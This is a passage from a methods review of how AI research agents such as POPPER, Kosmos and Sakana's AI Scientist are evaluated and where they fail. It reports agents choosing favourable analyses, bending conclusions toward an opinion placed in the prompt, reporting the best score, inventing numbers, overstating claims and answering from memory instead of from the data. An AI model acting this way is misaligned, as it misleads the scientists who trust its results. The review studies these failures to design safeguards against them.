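The developers also used DiscoveryBench, whose claims come from published research and each have their own dataset. After removing duplicates, they had 86 true claims and made as many permuted nulls. One of the true claims is that the use of hatchets and swords increased from 1700 BCE onwards while the use of daggers decreased. POPPER could run at most three tests per claim on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal.

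### Results

The table gives the Type I error rate and then the power of each method, averaged over five runs with a target error rate of 10%. All rows except the last use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CodeGen has the model write a program that tests the claim directly, Self-Refine adds a critic to CodeGen, and ReAct uses the think-execute-observe loop without POPPER's other parts. The figures are the same in the February 2025 preprint and the ICML version.

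| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| POPPER with likelihood ratios from the model | 15.2% / 42.8% | 1.6% / 18.5% | 18.0% / 35.7% |
| POPPER with CodeGen in place of ReAct | 14.0% / 54.4% | 10.5% / 52.6% | 9.0% / 45.0% |
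| Self-Refine | 11.7% / 47.6% | 10.0% / 18.3% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| ReAct | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 2.0% |
| CodeGen | 14.5% / 37.8% | 2.0% / 14.0% | 0.4% / 4.0% |
| CodeGen with o1 | 24.8% / 41.9% | 1.3% / 25.0% | 0.0% / 18.3% |

POPPER had the highest power of the methods that kept their error near the target. ReAct alone almost never accepted a gene claim, true or false. Self-Refine accepted true and false claims about interferon-gamma equally often, so its verdicts there were uninformative. When Huang and colleagues varied POPPER's target error rate and its budget of tests, the measured error stayed under control, and power rose with the number of tests.

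POPPER's error rate on DiscoveryBench, 10.3%, is slightly above the target. Huang and colleagues count it as controlled because they accept any method whose measured rate is within one standard deviation of the target, and its standard deviation over the five runs was 2.0 percentage points. This rule favours methods whose error rates vary more between runs. A method that averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 5 points would pass, while one that averaged 12.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points would fail. They also applied the rule inconsistently. Self-Refine's 11.7% on DiscoveryBench has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so it should pass, but they mark it as a failure in the published table.

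The results also depend on which claims were tested, so variation between runs is only part of the uncertainty. If we treat each average as the result of a single run, the 95% confidence interval for POPPER's error rate is about 5% to 19% on DiscoveryBench and 3% to 19% on IL-2. The interval for its power on IL-2, measured on 20 genes, is 37% to 77%. These results are compatible with good error control but do not establish it.

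### The choice of model

Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with five models, all from 2024. The last column, calculated from their IL-2 figures, gives the share of accepted claims that would be false if an agent proposed 1,000 regulators and 100 were correct.

| Model | DiscoveryBench error / power | IL-2 error / power | False share of accepted IL-2 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% / 84.4% | 78.0% / 83.5% | 89% |
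| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% / 69.0% | 11.6% / 51.5% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% / 73.0% | 9.6% / 38.5% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 56% |
| o1 | 9.1% / 65.4% | 3.1% / 33.6% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false IL-2 claims and 83.5% of the true ones, so its acceptance of a claim was almost no evidence that the claim was true. Under POPPER's statistical rule, which was the same for every model, a false claim would pass less than 2% of the time if the tests were valid and independent. Most of Haiku's p-values on these claims must therefore have been wrong or irrelevant. A developer who switches to a smaller model to save money can lose the rule's error guarantee entirely.

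Huang and colleagues say the other four models controlled error reasonably well, but Llama and GPT-4o fail the paper's own one-standard-deviation rule on DiscoveryBench. They also say that Sonnet led on IL-2, which is true of power among those four. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments might prefer o1, which accepted fewer true claims but also far fewer false ones.

On IL-2, POPPER with o1 accepted more true claims than the CodeGen baseline with o1 (33.6% against 25.0%) but also more false ones (3.1% against 1.3%), and with so few claims it is unclear which method is better. POPPER's advantage is much clearer on DiscoveryBench, where with o1 it had higher power than CodeGen (65.4% against 41.9%) and a lower error rate (9.1% against 24.8%).

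### The comparison with people

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two of the IL-2 claims, using the same tables as POPPER and a significance level of 10%. Half of the 18 claims were true and half were false. Six participants rated themselves experts at analysing genetic data, one intermediate and two beginners. They could use the internet and language models for help with code, statistics or general biology, but could not look up whether their claims were true.

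POPPER finished 9.7 times faster than the participants, wrote 3.6 times as much code and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. POPPER and the participants each accepted six of the nine true claims. POPPER's error rate was one in nine and the participants' was two in nine, a difference of one claim.

Huang and colleagues conclude that POPPER performed comparably to the experts. The difference in speed is large enough to be convincing, but the sample is far too small to establish equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for six out of nine is 30% to 93%. Even if POPPER had accepted all nine true claims, the difference would have been significant in a standard test only if the participants had missed at least five. The finding of "no significant difference" was therefore likely even if one side was considerably better.

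The study also left out much of what biologists normally do. A biologist who wanted to know whether a gene regulates IL-2 would begin by reading about the gene, but the rules prohibited this. In the ICML version, Huang and colleagues call the study a simplified imitation of real research.

### False claims that are too easy

The benchmark's most serious problem is that shuffling removes every association between genes, including those that come from cell composition. A test that mistakes such an association for regulation will therefore handle the benchmark's false claims correctly but accept false claims in real data.

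Suppose an agent tests 1,000 genes using only correlation with IL-2 across tissues. Fifty are regulators, 190 are non-regulators active mainly in T cells, and 760 are other non-regulators. The test accepts 90% of the first two groups and 5% of the third. It therefore accepts 45 true claims and 209 false ones, so its error rate is 22% (209 of 950 non-regulators) and 82% of the accepted claims are false. On shuffled data, the test would accept only 5% of claims. A benchmark like TargetVal would report 90% power and a 5% error rate.

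The definition of the Type I error rate as a worst case leads to the same conclusion. If P₀ is the set of all data distributions in which the main hypothesis is false, shuffling produces just one kind of distribution in that set, so

Type I error rate = sup over P in P₀ of P(accept) ≥ P_shuffled(accept).

The benchmark therefore estimates a lower bound on the error rate, whereas a user needs an upper bound.

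The true claims come with intact data and the false ones with shuffled data, so a program could even get a perfect score by detecting which tables had been shuffled, without using any information about IL-2.

Permuted nulls are still useful. As the ICML version points out, a claim about shuffled data must be false whether or not it was true of the original data, so the correct answer is known. Permuted nulls can reveal broken code, invalid p-values and faulty stopping rules, and they exposed the problems with Haiku and with Fisher's combined test. They also suit the many DiscoveryBench claims that describe a pattern in the data rather than a cause, such as the one about swords and daggers.

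Real genes that do not regulate IL-2 would make harder negatives. The genome-wide screens that supplied the true claims also covered thousands of genes with no detectable effect. An evaluator could pair each regulator with one of these genes that has similar expression across tissues. A pipeline that relied on T-cell abundance would then accept both members of a pair about equally often.

The drawback is that some of the supposed non-regulators would be regulators that the screen missed, perhaps because a guide RNA failed. A few such mistakes would raise the measured error rate only modestly. If 5% of the genes were mislabelled, a pipeline with a true error rate of 10% and 60% power would appear to have an error rate of 12.5%. The evaluator could reduce the problem by including only genes that T cells express and whose guides were shown to work.

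Researchers have used harder negatives for related problems. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent developed an algorithm for finding the DNA sequences that transcription factors bind. The benchmark compared bound sequences with shuffled versions for 132 transcription factors, and also with random stretches of the human genome for 53 of them. Real DNA contains repeats and other patterns that shuffling destroys, so an algorithm must also distinguish binding sites from those patterns.

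*When AI Does Science* (2025) audited three radiation biology hypotheses from KOSMOS, an autonomous AI scientist. One was that the expression of a set of 12 genes predicts patient outcomes. The audit compared the set's predictions with those of thousands of random 12-gene sets. This is a much stricter test than comparing them with shuffled data, because many genes vary together and a random set can predict outcomes well. In 2011, David Venet and colleagues found that more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes were significantly associated with breast cancer outcomes.

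### Remembered answers

A model may know the answer to a benchmark question before it sees any data. Schmidt and colleagues published their screens two years before the release of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, and textbooks describe several of the genes in T-cell signalling.

POPPER cannot accept a claim from memory alone, because it needs p-values. But a design agent that recognises a gene can choose tests that are likely to succeed. This would raise POPPER's measured power on the original data without raising its error rate on shuffled data, where no choice of test would help. Biologists routinely and reasonably use prior knowledge, but POPPER's power for well-known regulators may overstate its power for the unknown ones that a user hopes to find. The ICML version warns about this and recommends datasets that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, a condition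 that GTEx hardly meets.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how much agents rely on memory. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data from an existing benchmark and edited the data files in three ways:

- A null edit rearranged cells and genes without affecting the answer.
- A withdrawal removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene.
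- A flip changed the data so that they supported a different answer.

They used a statistic chosen in advance to check that the data supported what they intended after each edit. They counted an answer as evidence-grounded if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was withdrawn, and changed its answer to match when the evidence was flipped.

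| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The agents could answer most questions without opening a file. In one case, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, a gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels, and asked which gene identified those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer as correct.

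Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but the most responsive to the evidence. Part of its lead in responsiveness came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing. Those changes could be guesses. When Zhang and Li required an explicit warning, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

An agent can reasonably ignore flipped data in some cases, just as a biologist would suspect a labelling error if a file showed that neurons produce haemoglobin. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, which a good analyst would have reported. The multiple-choice format also lets agents find the answer by elimination, so the 41% average for the Claude agents does not apply to a pipeline that has to produce a p-value.

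The best evidence that memory was responsible comes from ten questions about genes in which Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed the flip in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data correctly, but often failed to when they recognised the genes.

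Hiding names is also useful outside benchmarks. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) gave Claude tables of 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked it to rank the best 20 drug targets using only the data provided. Hiding the names changed 16% of the choices on average, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. With or without names, the choices included the same number of targets of approved drugs. In colorectal cancer, KRAS rose from fifth to first when its name was visible, and the model justified this by citing existing drugs that were not in the table. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the less famous gene DPP8 fell from third to ninth with names visible.

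Data can reveal a gene's identity even when a code replaces its name. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. An evaluator would have to round or rescale such values, or check whether the model can guess the gene names.

### LUCA

In a synthetic network, the evaluator knows every connection and the agent has nothing to remember. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, generate artificial organisms with 20 genes, called G001, G002 and so on, and three measurable traits with invented names. The activity sᵢ of gene i, between 0 and 1 apart from noise, follows the rule

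sᵢ ← σ(β(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + εᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if gene j activates gene i and negative if gene j inhibits gene i. The other terms are the effect of external signals (cᵢ), the gene's own tendency to be active (bᵢ) and random noise (εᵢ). β controls how sharply genes respond. The program repeats the rule until the activities settle.

An agent can block, boost or partly suppress genes and observe the traits. It has 31 experiments, enough to try each gene once with a few left over. It then predicts the traits that result from changing both genes in each of two untested pairs. A trait prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.10 of the true value.

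Some organisms also have a fault, which can be a gene locked at high or low activity or an external signal that never switches off. The agent must name the fault and then find an intervention that returns the abnormal traits to their healthy range. It must commit to a diagnosis before trying any intervention as a rescue, so it cannot infer the fault from a successful rescue.

Gogleva and colleagues tested seven models released between 2024 and early 2026. The table shows average scores out of 1 on 20 faulty organisms of medium difficulty. Naming the right gene but the wrong type of fault earns 0.5 for diagnosis. The simple rule blocks each gene once and predicts by adding the separate effects.

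| Agent | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Simple rule | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Every model was better at rescue than at diagnosis. In one session on an easy organism, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that G012 was locked at high activity. Blocking G012 returned every trait to normal, but the real fault was G018, which was locked at low activity. A benchmark that scored only the outcome would have counted this as a complete success.

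The gap exists partly because rescue is easier. Several interventions can repair the same trait, and even the simple rule scored 0.70. Some faults also cannot be distinguished by their effects on the traits. Medium organisms have an average of 0.5 such alternatives each, so a perfect diagnosis score may be impossible. On hard organisms, where a quarter of the genes are hidden, GPT-5.1 did slightly better at diagnosis than at rescue.

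One result is difficult to explain in these ways. A signal that never switches off can look like a gene locked at high activity. An agent can tell them apart by activating the signal, which has no further effect if it is already on. In 56 sessions where a signal was the true cause, the models ran this experiment 36 times before committing to a diagnosis, yet only one session earned any credit, half a point. The models often chose the right experiment but failed to draw the right conclusion.

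The same distinction applies to real genes. If blocking gene A restores normal IL-2 production in diseased cells, A may be a good drug target, but the experiment does not show that A caused the disease. An agent's hypothesis that A caused the disease needs a separate test.

Replacing the codes with the names of real human genes made no measurable difference in LUCA, although hiding names made a large difference to Zhang and Li's agents. These results are consistent because LUCA assigns names to genes at random, so knowing what TP53 does in human cells does not help predict what it does in the artificial organism.

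LUCA is a simplified model of gene regulation, and agents see only three traits instead of thousands of RNA levels. In November 2026 Gogleva and colleagues added a note that later corrections to the software may change some scores. The approach could still supply the hard negatives that TargetVal lacks. An evaluator could generate two genes that rise and fall together because a hidden third gene controls both, then ask whether one regulates the other. The evaluator would know for certain that neither does, and a test based on correlation would get it wrong.

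### A checklist for a fair evaluation

1. Fix the model, the evidence threshold and the maximum number of tests before the evaluation starts, and repeat the evaluation whenever the model changes.
2. Use permuted nulls to find broken statistics, and real non-regulators with similar expression patterns to find confounded tests. Report the two error rates separately.
3. Include enough claims. With 50 false claims, the margin of error on a rate of 8% is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it is less than 2.
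4. Compare the power of different systems at the same measured error rate.
5. Run the pipeline with gene names hidden, and ask the model for its verdict without any data.
6. Remove or reverse the evidence for some true claims and check that the verdict changes.
7. Score the explanation separately from the outcome, and make the agent commit to it before it sees whether an intervention works.

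## Errors that survive the whole pipeline and the safeguards against them

Unlike an evaluator with an answer key, a biologist testing a new claim must recognise a pipeline's mistakes from the run itself. The mistakes below got past critics, filters and statistical rules. Most left a sign in the log or the code, but few left one in the final report.

### POPPER's failed runs

Huang and colleagues first read 20 randomly chosen logs of failed POPPER runs and drew up ten categories of failure. They then collected 128 benchmark runs that ended in the wrong verdict. For each run, they gave OpenAI's o1 the log, POPPER's conclusion and the correct answer, and asked it to choose one or more categories. The run counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

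| Failure | Share | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread p-value | 35.9% | 46 | The agent missed that a p-value was invalid, ignored a test's assumptions or drew the wrong conclusion |
| Ineffective test | 28.1% | 36 | The test could give only weak or inconclusive evidence |
| Broken implication | 17.2% | 22 | The test could succeed even if the main hypothesis was false |
| Wrong implementation | 8.6% | 11 | The code ran but contained an undetected mistake |
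| Data not found | 7.0% | 9 | The agent could not locate or prepare the data it needed |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | 1 | The agent invented data or a result |

People checked 30 of o1's labels and agreed with 28, but a person who sees a label before judging a log is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently. The categories also overlap. A p-value from a test that breaks the implication condition will almost certainly be misread too, yet the counts add up to less than 128, as they would if each run had only one cause. The low figure for hallucination is the most reliable result, because invented data are easier to recognise than a poor choice of test.

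The 128 runs include false claims that POPPER accepted and true claims that it missed. Huang and colleagues don't give the split, but at POPPER's published error rates and power on IL-2 and DiscoveryBench, about three-quarters of the wrong verdicts would be missed true claims. Ineffective tests mainly cause misses, so for a laboratory that wants to avoid false leads, broken implications matter more than their third place in the table suggests. They are probably also more common in real use than in the benchmark, because the shuffled data behind the benchmark's false claims contain no confounding by cell type.

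The analysis covers only failed runs, so it omits runs that reached the right answer for a bad reason. For example, POPPER correctly accepted LCP2 after a tissue test that many other white-blood-cell genes would have passed. The finding of no p-hacking (manipulating an analysis until it gives a significant result) therefore applies only to the failed runs.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that software now computes p-values routinely, but deciding whether a test is appropriate, has enough power and allows for multiple testing is not automated. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited 800 analyses against a list of 45 failure patterns. The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent noticed a problem and did not correct it. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake on P-Bench when it identified outliers and then fitted a linear regression anyway.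 Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all the failures in the audit. The average analysis had 16 failures, so many must have been minor, and the 82.5% is not a rate of false conclusions.

The sign of this failure is a warning in the log with no later change to the analysis. A pipeline could withhold the p-value until the agent has dealt with the warning or a person has dismissed it.

### The RAB39A run

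RAB39A was one of the false IL-2 claims, and POPPER accepted it because the question changed between the proposal and the code.

| Stage | Question or conclusion |
|---|---|
| Main hypothesis | Does RAB39A regulate the production of IL-2? |
| Proposed test | Do variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2? |
| Code | Do variants near RAB39A affect RAB39A's own expression in neutrophils? |
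| Verdict | RAB39A regulates the production of IL-2 |

The execution agent found a stored score for the link between a variant and RAB39A expression, converted it to an extremely small p-value and reported it as the result of the proposed test. Shuffling the data had probably left the score unchanged. The critic and the relevance checker could not catch this substitution because they read the proposal, not the code.

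Huang and colleagues consider the proposal valid and classify the failure as both a wrong implementation and a misread p-value. The proposal was reasonable, though a variant near RAB39A could also affect immune traits through a neighbouring gene. Fa and Culjak cite the case to argue for new experiments. An experiment would have exposed the false claim, but so would a few minutes of reading the code.

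The code contains no measurement of IL-2 or any other immune trait, which is a sign of the error. A person can catch it by writing down, without looking at the proposal, the null hypothesis the code tests, and then comparing it with the proposal. Running the same code on randomly chosen genes would also have revealed the error, because many of them would have passed too.

### Many defensible analyses

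Selective analysis is harder to detect because every line of code can be correct. Suppose an agent tests whether GRAP2 and IL-2 are correlated across GTEx tissues. It can calculate a Pearson correlation on TPM or log TPM, or a Spearman correlation. It can include the cell lines or leave them out. It can adjust for GAPDH, for an estimated T-cell fraction or for nothing, and it can use IL-2 alone or an average over IL-2 pathway genes. These choices give 36 analyses, most of which a reviewer would accept. If there were no real correlation and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 84%. The analyses overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but an agent that reports only the one with the lowest p-value will have a false-positive rate well above 5%.

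A researcher who makes each choice after seeing the data may run only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths in 2013, and pointed out that it can happen without any intention to cheat. Human experts also disagree when they analyse the same data. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not.

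Fa and Culjak compare data analysis with programming to argue that agents make the problem worse. A coding agent runs each draft against tests that can fail, so repeated attempts eliminate wrong programs. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset has no such test. Each new choice of sample, variables or model adds another plausible result, and only new measurements can rule many of them out.

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard, under which every claim based on an agent's analysis must come with serious attempts to refute it. Researchers have always known they should do this but often lacked the time. Agents remove that excuse because they can try to refute an analysis, as well as produce one, at almost no cost. Journals would require a runnable analysis with each paper, and reviewers would use agents to challenge its main claim. An agent's result would be called a hypothesis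 until an experiment confirmed it.

The argument about cost is persuasive, but reanalyzing the same data can show only that a result is fragile. If GRAP2 and IL-2 are correlated because T cells express both, the correlation may survive dozens of reanalyses. The vitamin D demonstration also provides limited evidence of what agents do on their own, because the prompts specified most of the analysis choices. One prompt required the agent to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for at least seven variables, while the other required it to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex.

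### Experiments with many AI analysts

Two larger studies from 2026 left more of the choices to the agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran 4,946 analyses with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents worked on three datasets (the referee data, a trial of AI coding tools and an American election survey), each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to search for support. From the first extreme to the second, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the survey and 66 on the coding trial. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

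Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent an opinion could be enough to shift its conclusions. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph of opinion and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents given opposing opinions tended to reach opposing conclusions, and the gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. On the biology question, agents given the opinion that the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight reported larger effects than agents given a sceptical one.

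The gap shrank but remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real association, so the agents' beliefs can produce opposing results from noise.

The two studies differ on how much a mere belief matters, possibly because their agents made different numbers of attempts. After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. One agent took a negative association as evidence against immigration, while another attributed an almost identical association to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to fit 100 models, so those with only a mild belief had less opportunity to act on it.

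Reviewers who saw only a summary of the chosen analysis rarely objected. GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between opposing beliefs. Most human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled analyses (78%), but individual reviewers agreed only weakly. Bertran and colleagues instead gave an AI auditor the full transcript of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which the prompt encouraged a search for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. These rejections narrowed the differences between conclusions but did not eliminate them. The studies used different instructions, so the comparison is not exact, but a search for a favourable result is easier to see in a transcript than in a report.

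### What experts found in Kosmos reports

Kosmos, the AI scientist behind the three radiation biology hypotheses, runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a research goal. Its agents analyse the data and read papers in parallel, and the system combines their findings into reports that cite code or a publication for every statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see Kosmos's code or citations and had to reproduce each result themselves or search the literature for support.

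| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements use the literature to interpret the data, so they usually include the claim that a reader would act on. Only 19 were evaluated, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, but it is probably lower than for data analysis statements. Errors also accumulate along an argument, so a conclusion that needs one correct statement of each type will be right about 41% of the time if errors are independent. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims.

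One of the showcased discoveries, Kosmos's proposed mechanism for how a DNA variant protects against type 2 diabetes, includes a weak link of this kind. Kosmos tested whether five nearby genes were known targets of any of 12 transcription factors whose binding the variant might disrupt. One factor, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042 in one database but 0.31 in another. Even 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck, and Kosmos searched several databases. It still included ATF3 in the mechanism. The researchers' follow-up checks supported a role for one of the five genes, SSR1, but did not address ATF3.

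A reader can spot an overreaching synthesis by checking which analysis or paper supports each link in its argument. A link should get a separate test if it has no support of its own, or if its only support is one p-value just under 0.05 from a wide search.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana's AI Scientist of 2024 and its successor show how such errors have changed. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the original system with GPT-4o to study ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation software. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was meant to save energy but used more computation, while reporting better accuracy. Several papers contained invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system also labelled well-known methods as novel. A careful reader could have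 found most of these faults in the finished papers, although Beel and colleagues thought a superficial reviewer might miss them.

The successor, AI Scientist-v2, made subtler errors. *ScientistOne* (2026) compared the scores in papers by several AI systems with the results of rerunning their code, and AI Scientist-v2 had the most errors, with seven. In four, the program selected its best solution from the first two stages of its search but gave the writing model results from all four stages, and the writing model reported the most favourable score. In two others, a tuning step ran during the search but not during the final evaluation, so the reported score did not match. *ScientistOne* presents a competing system, so its ranking calls for caution, but these faults are specific enough for anyone with the code to check.

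If the model that writes the report has access to every p-value from the exploratory stage of an expression pipeline, it could report a number that does not come from the final run. A program can prevent this by rerunning the chosen analysis and giving the writing model only that result. Beel and colleagues propose research logs, which would let a reader trace each number to the run that produced it.

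### The safeguards and the evidence for them

| Failure | Sign | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The p-value answers another question | The code does not measure the outcome in the claim | A person states which null the code tests | Proposed |
| The result is commonplace | Random genes do equally well | Negative-control genes | Tested on a few hypotheses |
| The agent chose a favourable analysis | Similar analyses disagree | A plan registered before the data are seen | Partial plans tested, with limited success |
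| The report omits unfavourable results | The transcript contains analyses missing from the report | A log of every test | Tested outside gene expression |
| The result is specific to one dataset | The effect disappears in new samples | A held-out cohort | Tested on single findings |
| The agent ignored a known fault | A warning with no later change | Stopping until someone resolves it | Proposed |

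**A registered plan.** Registering only part of a plan does not prevent selective analysis. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, and their agents still produced different results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou did the same and still found a similar gap between agents given opposing beliefs. A more detailed plan may work better. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the referee data and let them depart from it for good reason, the estimates clustered around the team's result. However, this test covered only one method, and the dataset is famous, so the expected answer may have been in the models' training data.

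An agent could write and save its complete code using a copy of the expression table with shuffled IL-2 values, then run the code once, unchanged, on the real table. This would prevent the agent from choosing an analysis by its result, but it would not correct a bad plan, such as one that ignores differences in T-cell numbers.

*When AI Does Science* tested the use of negative-control genes on the three Kosmos hypotheses. One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53. In the four available cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. The sample was too small to settle the question, because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways and even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 0.083.

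The 12-gene signature for prostate cancer ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random signatures did, but 37% of random signatures had an effect at least as large. The clearest success was the gene CDO1, whose expression predicted how strongly 16 breast cancer cell lines switched on a set of genes after radiation. The correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well.

That last figure does not account for selection. In a table of 10,000 genes, 39 would do as well as CDO1, and an agent that searched the table for strong predictors would naturally return one of them. Comparing a result with random genes can therefore show that it is common, but an unusual result still needs to be tested on new data. The study used the same datasets as Kosmos, a limitation its authors acknowledge. For claims about IL-2, the control genes should also match the candidate's expression across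 cell types.

One safeguard is to check a finding in a held-out cohort, meaning data the system has not used. Mitchener and colleagues did this for some Kosmos findings. One was that neurons in a brain region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease express less of several flippase genes as mice age. Flippases keep a particular fat molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos proposed that, as expression falls, the molecule appears on the outside, where it signals immune cells to consume the neuron. Another group's mouse data showed the same fall in expression, and human data showed a similar trend.

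The effect in the second mouse dataset was smaller. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that a difference in sequencing method contributed, but effects that an agent selects because they are striking also tend to shrink in new data. The replication supports the change in expression but not the rest of the mechanism, because RNA data do not show which side of the membrane the molecule is on. A held-out cohort is also fully reliable for only one test. If the agent sees the result, revises the claim and tests it again on the same cohort, the second test is no longer independent.

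A log of every test guards against unreported attempts, which can invalidate even a careful rule for combining results. Suppose an execution agent runs three independent versions of each test and reports only the smallest p-value. With POPPER's conversion formula, each e-value would then have a mean of 1.6 under the null instead of 1, and the product of five would have a mean of 10.5. The threshold of 10 would no longer guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate. POPPER's published algorithm lets the execution agent try again only when an attempt fails, so the log has to show why each attempt counted as a failure.

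The log should contain the code, not just answers to a fixed list of questions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 details recovered from agents' analyses did not fit a standard list of analytical choices, and in one case an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Many biology agents do not yet keep adequate records. Pham and Hy found that the ability to replay an analysis and trace its sources lags behind planning and tool use.

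Miao, Pritchard and Zou use complete logs to measure how unusual a reported result is. Agents with different beliefs analyse the same data many times, and a reviewer model removes analyses with major errors. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the rest, a reported result t has the m-value

m(t) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

An m-value varies the analysis while keeping the data fixed, unlike a p-value, which concerns new data under a fixed analysis. If 12 of 1,000 logged analyses gave a correlation at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024.

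For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review, at a total cost of about $100. The middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the results human teams reported, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5% by this measure, which is consistent with selective reporting. It could also mean that people consider analyses that agents do not, since about 20% of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried. Repeating the analyses with GPT-5.4 gave very similar m-values.

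Nobody could test whether results with low m-values are more often false, because the true answer to the immigration question is unknown. The method also cannot detect an error that most analyses share, such as confounding by cell type, because the result will have an ordinary m-value.

One safeguard is to have a person read the code and complete the sentence "This p-value would be small if …". Human review is not automatically reliable, as the weak agreement between reviewers of the immigration and health analyses shows. But those reviewers had to judge whether an analysis contained any major error, using only a summary. Explaining what would make one p-value small is a narrower task and may be easier.

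For RAB39A, the sentence would end "variants near RAB39A changed its expression in neutrophils", which is not about IL-2. For the first GRAP2 test, it would end "GRAP2 and IL-2 rose and fall together across tissues for any reason", which should lead the reviewer to consider T cells as the reason. The sentence can therefore expose both faulty code and a broken implication. Since POPPER runs up to five tests per gene, 1,000 candidates could produce 5,000 p-values, too many for one person to read. The reviewer could instead check only the tests behind accepted claims, starting with the one that contributed the largest e-value, which was the faulty test in the RAB39A run.

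## What happened when agents' hypotheses reached the laboratory

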